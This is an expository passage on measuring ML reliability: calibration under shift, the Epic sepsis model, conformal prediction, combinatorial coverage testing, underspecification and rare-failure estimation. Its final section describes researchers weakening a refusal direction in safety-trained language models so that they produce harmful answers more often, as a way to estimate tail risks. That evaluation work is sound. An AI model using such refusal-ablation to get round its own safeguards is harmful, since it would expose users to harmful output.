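A further experiment by Hekler and colleagues suggests that the exception is narrow. They trained four of the designs further on collections of medical images and distorted one collection, photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error then rose along with classification error for every network, including the newer ones. They conclude that the networks' robustness on ImageNet came from training on vast numbers of similar pictures rather than from their design. A hospital therefore can't assume that a network that is well calibrated on web photographs will also be well calibrated on its scans.

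### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows that a prediction model in everyday use can perform differently from one hospital to the next. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an electronic health records company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score is high.

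In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also found that the model was poorly calibrated. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

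The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. If two teams count different patients as having sepsis, the same score can be calibrated under one team's definition and badly miscalibrated under the other's.

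*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites later evaluations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Differences in how common sepsis was could not explain this range, because AUC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, and the size of each group doesn't affect it. The patients must have differed in other ways that affected the model's scores, or the studies must have defined or measured sepsis differently. In either case, correcting for the local sepsis rate would not have been enough.

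Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, but according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the second trains on local data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using the same definition throughout. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. The table shows the second version at the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

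| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A flagged patient was less likely to have sepsis at Michigan than at Emory, even though sepsis was more common at Michigan, which by itself would have had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay. At Michigan, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory.

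The thresholds don't transfer either. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. This alone doesn't prove poor calibration, since the patients differ and each system tuned its own copy of the model. The researchers plotted calibration separately for each system and recommend that hospitals validate the model locally.

These figures also exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour for patients who did not yet have a blood count, because such scores are unreliable. The validation therefore gives no evidence about patients who develop sepsis before the laboratory reports a blood count.

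### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Developers can train a language model to state better confidences, but only on questions with known answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (*CALIBER*, 2026) used 30,000 mathematics problems to train two models to state their confidence, then tested them on other kinds of question. Both models are small by current standards, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters.

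Each model gives one confidence before it reasons about a problem and another after it answers. For a confidence p, the training reward is 1 − (p − target)², which works like the Brier score. The target for the earlier confidence is the share of several attempts at the same problem that succeed. The target for the later one is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model also earns a reward for correct answers, since otherwise it could earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

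The table shows the ECE of the later confidence. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA are sets of factual questions. "Accuracy reward only" means the researchers rewarded the model for answering correctly but not for stating its confidence well.

| Model and training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, accuracy reward only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
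| 7 billion, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30 billion, accuracy reward only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30 billion, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The confidence training helped on every set of questions, so some of what the models learned was not specific to mathematics. But calibration was usually worse outside mathematics, and worst on SimpleQA, where both models answered only about 5% of questions correctly. The larger model's ECE of 0.399 there implies an average confidence of around 45%.

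Good calibration on mathematics did not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues also trained the larger model with a simpler method, in which it states its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost the same as with CALIBER, but rose to 0.190 on GPQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. The accuracies and ECEs are consistent with a model that gives about 80% confidence on every question, which would be close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics but far above its 5% accuracy on SimpleQA.

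The researchers found a similar effect when they swapped the targets for the two confidences. The swap slightly improved the smaller model's ECE on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but worsened it on SimpleQA, from 0.296 to 0.529. They suggest that a model learns from the earlier confidence to recognize signs that a question is difficult, but they have not tested this explanation directly. The mathematics scores are also slightly better than they should be, because the team used the same test problems to decide which stage of training to keep.

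### Conformal prediction after a shift

Split conformal prediction also loses its guarantee under a shift, because the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. Suppose a tenth of the pictures at the biologists' camera-trap sites are taken at night, and the biologists have labelled 90 daytime pictures and 9 night pictures. Suppose the model performs so poorly on night pictures that all 9 have higher scores than any daytime picture. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, which is the highest daytime score. At a new site where half the pictures are taken at night, the prediction sets would contain the true species for nearly every daytime picture but almost no night pictures, so coverage would fall to about 50%.

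Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for covariate shift by counting some calibration cases more than others. The weight of a case with input x is

w(x) = frequency of x in the new conditions / frequency of x in the old conditions

Each night picture has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime picture has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The 90 daytime pictures then have a total weight of 50 and the 9 night pictures 45. A new night picture adds 5, which brings the total to 100. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90, which takes all the daytime pictures and 8 of the 9 night ones. A new night picture has an 80% chance of scoring no higher than the eighth smallest of the nine night scores, so coverage is about 80% at night and nearly 100% by day, which averages 90%.

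To use this method, the biologists need to know how the input frequencies have changed. They can estimate the weights from unlabelled pictures, for example by training a second model to distinguish pictures from the old and new sites. But they must assume that the relation between picture and species hasn't changed. For label shift, they would instead weight each case by how much more or less common its species has become, which requires the new species frequencies.

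Weighting cannot replace missing data. If night pictures were very rare at the old sites, each would get a very large weight. Once the new picture's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, the set has to include every species. If the old sites had no night pictures, the weight for a night picture would be undefined.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, requires no knowledge of the new conditions in advance, but it needs the true answer after each prediction. It adjusts the permitted miss rate α_t as it goes:

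α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises the permitted rate by 0.001. The permitted rate stays level only if there are nine successes for every miss.

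This gives a guarantee for any kind of shift. If α_t falls to zero, the sets contain every species and can't miss, so α_t rises again. If it reaches 1, the sets are empty and always miss, so it falls. Since α_t can't drift far, its rises after successes and its falls after misses must nearly cancel in the long run. With these settings and a starting rate of 0.1, the average miss rate is within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 1 point after 10,000.

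The guarantee is an average over time, so the misses can cluster in the weeks after a change. The method also depends on quick feedback. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

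## Why can tests cover every factor and still miss combinations of factors?

A detector can fail far more often on the road than in the test, even if each condition is exactly as common in both, because the conditions coincide more often on the road. Suppose low sun shines into the camera in 2% of the 10,000 test images and a pedestrian wears pale clothes in 2%, independently of the sun. The detector misses every pedestrian in pale clothes against low sun and makes no other mistakes.

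About four test images show both conditions, so the overall error rate is 0.04%. Scoring each condition separately revealed SMIRK's trouble with partly visible pedestrians, but it helps little here, because the 200 low-sun images include four errors, a rate of 2%, as do the 200 images with pale clothes.

The car is then used in a seaside town, where people in pale clothes walk home from the beach at sunset. Low sun and pale clothes each still occur in 2% of images, but half of the low-sun images now also show pale clothes. Both conditions are present in 1% of images, so the error rate is 1%, 25 times the test result. Engineers who compared the frequency of each condition in the test and in the town would find no difference.

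### Interaction effects

An interaction effect is an effect of two or more factors together that the effect of each alone does not predict. Write e₀ for the error rate with neither condition, e_A and e_B for the rates with only one, and e_AB for the rate with both. If the two effects simply add up, then e_AB = e_A + e_B − e₀. The interaction is the departure from that sum:

interaction = e_AB − e_A − e_B + e₀

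For the detector this is 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100 percentage points. The result depends on whether effects are added or multiplied. If the error rate is 1% with neither condition and 5% with either one alone, adding the effects gives an expected rate of 9% with both, while multiplying them gives 25%. A measured rate of 15% would be above the additive prediction and below the multiplicative one, so anyone reporting an interaction should state which scale they used.

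In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table gives the error rates of one program, Face++.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Women | 6.0% | 34.5% |

Darker skin made no difference for men, and lighter-skinned women had an error rate of 6%. Adding the separate effects of skin tone and gender predicts a rate of about 6% for darker-skinned women, but their actual rate was almost 29 points higher because of the interaction between the two. Scoring one attribute at a time gave 21.3% for all women and 16.5% for all darker-skinned people, which makes one severe problem look like two moderate ones.

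Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not included, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The three companies were able to reduce their errors substantially, and the contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publishing the score for the combination prompted them to do so.

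In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut eight kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. Each object and each background appeared equally often in every test set, so the sets differed only in how these two factors were combined. Compared with a plain grey background, a building lowered accuracy by 51 points for aeroplanes but only 2 points for dogs, and slightly raised it for trains. Clouds lowered accuracy for aeroplanes by only 4 points.

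Li used 20 image classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings of objects with backgrounds. He then tested that pairing on other classifiers and new photographs, because a pairing chosen as the worst of so many will look harder than it is on the data used to choose it. Mean accuracy was 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Most of the drop came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Pictures made by pasting objects onto backgrounds are artificial, but natural photographs would rarely include enough trucks on the sea to measure accuracy on that combination.

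### How many combinations there are

Suppose engineers describe each image by ten factors, such as light, rain and distance, with four values each. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, and each choice allows 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs. For t of k factors with v values each, the number is

C(k, t) · vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. That gives 7,680 triples and 1,048,576 combinations of all ten factors. A box-shaped envelope includes all of them.

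An image described by ten factors has a value for each, so it contains 45 pairs and 120 triples of values. If testers can choose their cases, they need few to include every pair. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two factors of three values and two factors of two values. Of the 36 combinations, 34 are valid, and nine well-chosen test cases contain every valid pair. Software testers call such a set a covering array.

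Engineers who rely on recordings can't choose combinations in this way. If each factor has one value that occurs in only 2% of images, as low sun does, more than nine in ten combinations of three such rare values will be missing from 10,000 images, even if the factors are independent. If a team records all its rain in autumn and all its low sun in summer, it will also have no images of rain with low sun.

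### Combinatorial coverage

Combinatorial coverage measures how many of the possible combinations a data set contains. If D_t is the set of t-way combinations that appear at least once in data set D, and U_t is the set of all valid ones, then

coverage_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

where the bars mean the number of items in a set. The following four images describe the pedestrian by three factors.

| Image | Light | Place | Pedestrian |
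|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Crosswalk | On foot |
| 2 | Day | Elsewhere | Pushing a bicycle |
| 3 | Night | Crosswalk | Pushing a bicycle |
| 4 | Night | Elsewhere | On foot |

Every value appears twice, and all 12 pairs of values appear, so two-way coverage is 100%. Three-way coverage is only 50%, because four of the eight triples are missing. One missing triple is a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk.

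A crash with these features happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. A test car with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman crossing a dry road lit by street lamps. She was outside a crosswalk and, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, walking a bicycle.

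The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system kept changing its label for her and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

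Several conditions combined in this crash, but we can't establish an interaction effect without error rates for the other combinations. The system detected her despite the darkness, but it was not programmed to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that might have been enough to make it fail in daylight too. Whether the car hit her also depended on the operator, so a test of the software alone would have left out a condition that mattered.

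### Comparing two data sets

Engineers often want to know which combinations are new in a particular place, rather than what share of all possible combinations they have. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed set-difference coverage for this. For new data T and older data S, it is

difference_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

where T_t \ S_t is the set of combinations that appear in T but not in S. If the new data contain the four images in the table and one of a person pushing a bicycle at night away from a crosswalk, the two-way difference is 0 and the three-way difference is 1/5, or 20%. The order matters, because difference_t(S, T) instead measures how many of the older combinations have disappeared.

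Both measures record whether a combination appears, not how often. The detector's four test images of pale clothes in low sun are enough for that pair to count as covered, so set-difference coverage does not change when the pair becomes 25 times as common in the seaside town. Engineers would have to score the four images separately to notice that the detector failed on all of them.

### Whether missing combinations predict errors

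Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits, then ran it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images for each angle. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and where it lies on a map of 25 regions. A second network produced the map by placing similar images near one another.

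An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of values was absent from the upright digits. At 15 degrees, the first network classified 96% of covered images correctly and 81% of uncovered ones. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%, and at 90 degrees they were 21% and 9%. Images with missing pairs were therefore harder to classify, even when compared with images at the same rotation.

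Part of this result follows from the choice of factors. The correct digit is one of them, so an uncovered pair might be a "4" in a region of the map where the upright data contain only other digits. Such an image looks like a different digit, which helps explain why a network misreads it. Because the correct digit is a factor, the engineers also need an image's label to tell whether it is covered, so they could not use these factors to warn of errors on unlabelled images.

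The comparison between whole data sets is less convincing. As the rotation grew from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of new pairs stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend. Only the reverse measure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated data, rose steadily, from 4% to 28%. Cody and colleagues report this as a correlation between coverage and error, but anything that grows with rotation would also correlate with error across the seven angles.

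Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, trained three kinds of classifier on each of six small public data sets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast tumours. They split the test cases by whether the classifier got them right, then measured what share of the training combinations was missing from each group. The two groups differed in 17 of the 18 pairings of data set and classifier. Cody and Freeman take this as evidence that coverage can be used to anticipate errors.

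The size of the groups could explain much of that difference. A group of 10 cases can't contain as many combinations as a group of 100, and a good classifier makes few errors. Cody and Freeman report that the gap between the groups grew with accuracy, as we would expect if size were the cause. The one pairing with almost no gap involved a classifier with 48% accuracy, which made about as many errors as correct predictions.

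Using missing combinations to choose which data to label has also had mixed results. In the digit study, further training on uncovered images alone did not improve average accuracy. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) had better results in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* when they favoured cases that both contained missing combinations and left the model uncertain. This method came first in six of their comparisons, but an older method that ignores combinations and picks the cases on which several models disagree most came first in seven.

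### Why software evidence may not carry over

Combinatorial testing owes much of its appeal to a finding about ordinary software. Cody and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo for the claim that interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all failures. Cody and Freeman say most faults involve two to four components. Katragadda and colleagues likewise relied on failures involving few factors when they searched for missing combinations of up to six. If no failure needs more than four factors, a test set with every four-way combination will trigger every failure, even if it contains only a tiny share of all possible inputs.

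This is plausible for conventional programs because programmers write explicit conditions, such as "if the landing gear is up and the altitude is below 500 feet". A faulty instruction that runs under that condition fails whenever the condition is true, so one test is enough to find it. A neural network has no such conditions. It may be right about one image of a cyclist at night in rain and wrong about another, even though both images belong to the same combination.

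Testers therefore need enough images of each combination to estimate its error rate. Even if they can stage every image, they need at least 1,600 images to have 100 of each of the 720 pairs, and at least 6,400 to have 100 of each triple. With recordings they need far more, because they must keep recording until they have enough images of the rarest combination.

In *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading* (2019), Li, Ma, Xu and Cao argued that dividing the space into discrete combinations leaves natural inputs sparse and adversarial ones abundant, so a test set may reach high coverage mainly by including unnatural inputs. They also found no correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs that a network got wrong.

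Cody and colleagues reply that set-difference coverage avoids the first problem, because it compares two sets of natural data, and that their digit results refute the second. This reply only partly succeeds, because the critics measured combinations of activity inside a network, while Cody and colleagues measured properties of the images. Finding a correlation with one measure does not show that it exists with the other.

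Wan and Wang (2026) tested covering arrays directly in *M3-Test*. They gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs, such as what colour an object is. They damaged each photograph in five ways, including blur and noise, and each question in five ways, including typing errors, at four strengths each. This gave 40 tests with one change and 400 that combined a changed photograph with a changed question. The combined tests reused the damaged photographs and questions from the single-change tests, so a new failure could only come from combining them.

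One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. It failed 155 of these (29%) under at least one combination of changes. For Qwen3-VL the figure was 170 of 658 (26%). Only about 0.5% of the combined tests failed, so an average score would not have shown how many questions were affected. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, which rules out chance variation as the main cause. A manual review of 71 failures upheld only 57, so some of the failures are grading errors. All four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

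Wan and Wang then limited testers to 25 combined tests per question and compared ways to choose them. The table gives the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models failed most | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays included every pair of values from four factors: the kind and strength of damage to the photograph, and the kind and strength of damage to the question. They did better than chance but missed over 40% of the affected questions, because a failure often required particular values of all four factors. Past failures were a much better guide, but if no earlier tests exist, collecting them takes hundreds of thousands of model calls.

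### Choosing factors and their values

A coverage figure depends on which factors someone has listed. In the digit study, leaving out the map region removed the correlation with error entirely, because the amount of ink and the presence of a loop barely change when a digit rotates. Wiesbrock says it is impossible to list every driving situation. He notes that carmakers often organise test conditions with classification trees, which divide each factor into branches, but he considers an operational design domain too complex for a tree.

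Engineers can also reach 100% two-way coverage with fewer tests by grouping the same conditions differently. Wan and Wang point out that if each damaged photograph is one value of a single factor, and each damaged question is one value of another, two-way coverage requires all 400 combinations. If the kind and strength of damage are separate factors, 25 tests are enough.

Continuous quantities have to be divided into bins. If the sun's height has a single bin from 0 to 20 degrees, a recording at 18 degrees covers it, although glare may only be a problem below 5 degrees. Finer bins reduce this risk but increase the number of combinations. With eight values per factor instead of four, ten factors have 2,880 pairs and more than a billion full combinations. Cody and Freeman used a clustering algorithm to divide each factor into five groups of similar values. The algorithm groups values by where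 the data are concentrated, so the boundaries between groups may not fall where the model's behaviour changes.

In aviation, Stefani and colleagues shorten the list of combinations to test by ruling out physically impossible ones and grouping related parameters. They also allow sparser testing of combinations that matter less for safety. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* recommends checking the frequencies of the parameters before their combinations, because adding data to correct the frequencies would change which combinations are present.

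### Models that differ only outside the test

When combinations are missing, engineers also can't tell which rule a model has learned. Suppose that in the recordings, every pedestrian is on a crosswalk and every crosswalk has a pedestrian on it. A detector that responds to people and one that responds to white stripes then make the same predictions and get the same score. Their predictions would differ only for people away from crosswalks and for empty crosswalks, and the test set contains neither.

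D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases in which the wrong rule scores better on the recorded data, as it would if stripes were easier to see than people. Training would then favour the stripes every time. If the two rules score equally well, which one the model learns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and the order of its training data.

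One of their examples needs only two quantities. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. The two models fit the early records equally well, but at the peak the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second about 5%.

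The researchers found the same problem in models that predict eye pressure from genes. Some genetic variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another. They built 1,000 models that used different stand-ins, and all performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study. Performance varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' results on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the model that performed best on British participants would have been little better than choosing one at random for the non-British group.

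They also trained 50 image networks on ImageNet with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

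Underspecification explains why these networks differ from one another, but not why all of them do so badly on pixelated images. The average drop of 56 points is much larger than the differences between seeds. Underspecification also had a smaller effect on ObjectNet, the set of deliberately difficult photographs, where the standard deviation was about twice that on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

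Calibration can be underspecified too. The researchers trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. Two of the networks had nearly identical reliability diagrams for each of the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different diagrams for a fifth type. A hospital that checked calibration only on the first four types would have had no reason to prefer either network.

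In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers write down what a model must do beyond scoring well and design stress tests for each requirement. For the crosswalk example, that means collecting images of people away from crosswalks and of empty crosswalks. Even a few dozen of these would distinguish the two detectors, whereas another 10,000 images like the old ones would not.

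Engineers can also retrain a model with different seeds and measure where the copies disagree, which requires no labels, to help decide where to look. Pairs of the 50 ImageNet networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary test images and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images of the same kinds of object. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if stripes are the easier rule to learn, all the copies may learn it and make the same mistakes.

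## How can the rate of a rare failure be known before release?

A few dozen images are enough to expose a combination of conditions under which a detector usually fails, but they can't establish the rate of a failure that occurs once in a million uses, or one that nobody knows the conditions for. In those cases, testers need either a very large number of trials or a way to learn more from each one.

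### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can reject any p that would have given such a clean record a chance of less than 5%. The largest p they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean trials and 0.03% after 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

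*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter version. Its interval has a lower and an upper limit and divides the permitted 5% error between them, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n when no failures are observed.

A system's true failure rate has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. Over three million trials, a system with a true rate of one in a million has a 95% chance of failing at least once, and one with a true rate of one in ten million still has a 26% chance. Testing can continue after one failure, but the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers then need 4.7 million trials in total.

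RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Driving 100 million miles without a death would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate was below 3 per 100 million, almost three times the human rate.

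Measuring the rate of a more common kind of accident takes less driving. If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, a fleet that drives three million miles without one has shown with about 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. But inferring the death rate from the injury rate assumes that the two fall together. They may not, because a fleet that rarely hits other cars might still fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

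Like any test score, the result holds only if the test cases are drawn independently from the conditions of future use and the model stays fixed. Strictly speaking, testing must therefore start over with each new version of the software, unless the engineers can argue that the change could not have made anything worse.

### What a clean record predicts

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but not the chance that the next few million trials will also be free of failures. To calculate that, testers need a prior, a distribution describing what they believed about the failure rate before the test. Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a discouraging result about this in 1993.

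Suppose the testers consider every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m trials are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) over all rates, divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After n clean trials, the chance that the next n will all be clean is almost exactly one half. Three million clean trials, for example, give only about an even chance that another three million will be clean. To be 95% sure that a million trials in use will all be clean, testers need about 19 million clean trials beforehand.

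The uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the system fails on more than half its trials, which is implausible for a product close to release. Testers with good reason to expect a low failure rate can start from a more favourable prior. But if they claim a rate of one in a million after only 10,000 trials, nearly all the support for that claim comes from the prior. They then have to justify the prior with something other than the trials, such as an analysis of the design, which is hardly possible for a neural network.

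### Importance sampling

Testers can reduce the number of trials by making failures more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. In importance sampling, they draw cases from a distribution q that is richer in failures than the real distribution p. They then give each case x the weight p(x)/q(x). Write h(x) = 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate from N draws is

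R̂ = (1/N) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Weighted conformal prediction uses the same ratio to correct for a shift that has already happened. Here the testers create the shift themselves.

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector in a simulator. Low sun and pale clothes occur together in 1 in 1,000 real scenes, and the detector fails on a tenth of those scenes and on no others. Its failure rate is therefore 1 in 10,000, and 500 ordinary scenes would contain 0.05 failures on average. If the engineers instead draw all 500 scenes from those with low sun and pale clothes, they can expect about 50 failures. Each of these scenes is 1,000 times as common in the test as in reality, so its weight is 0.001, and the estimate is

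(50 × 0.001) / 500 = 0.0001

The number of failures varies by chance, with a standard error of about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 555,000 scenes for the same precision.

### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose the detector also misses people carrying umbrellas in the rain at night, which adds one more failure per 10,000 scenes. The true rate is then 2 in 10,000, but the engineers draw only scenes with low sun and pale clothes. They still estimate 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 13%, because their data include none of the umbrella failures. The method requires q to give some probability to every case in which the system can fail.

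Engineers can meet this requirement by drawing a tenth of the scenes from the ordinary distribution. The estimate is then correct on average, but the 50 or so ordinary scenes include an umbrella failure in only about one test in 200. In that test, the umbrella scene has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 2%, a hundred times the true rate. In the other 199, the engineers report about half the true rate.

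Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

Here r is the share of draws that are failures. D is zero if the sampler makes every failure more common by the same factor, and it grows as the factors become more unequal. In the first example, r is 0.1 and D is 0, which gives the 13%. With the umbrella failures and the mixed sampler, D is over 2,000, and the true standard error is about seven times the failure rate. The engineers would usually calculate a standard error of 14%, because they can estimate D only from the failures they have drawn. A small calculated standard error is therefore no evidence that the sampler has found every kind of failure.

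### Rare answers from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random from probabilities it calculates. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

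To estimate such rates from fewer answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and weakened it, so that the altered model gives harmful answers much more often. Under either model, an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The researchers can therefore calculate every weight exactly, whereas engineers testing self-driving cars have to estimate how common each scene is.

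If the altered model differs too much from the original, the weights can become erratic. To prevent this, the researchers mixed the two models' token probabilities or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings automatically on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and the researchers report that 500 answers are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

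This saving is far smaller than in the detector example, where the same weight applied to every failure. The evidence is also weaker at the lowest rates. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, but at a rate of 1 in 10,000 these contain one harmful answer on average and none in 37% of cases. They left out the requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes affect both estimates alike.

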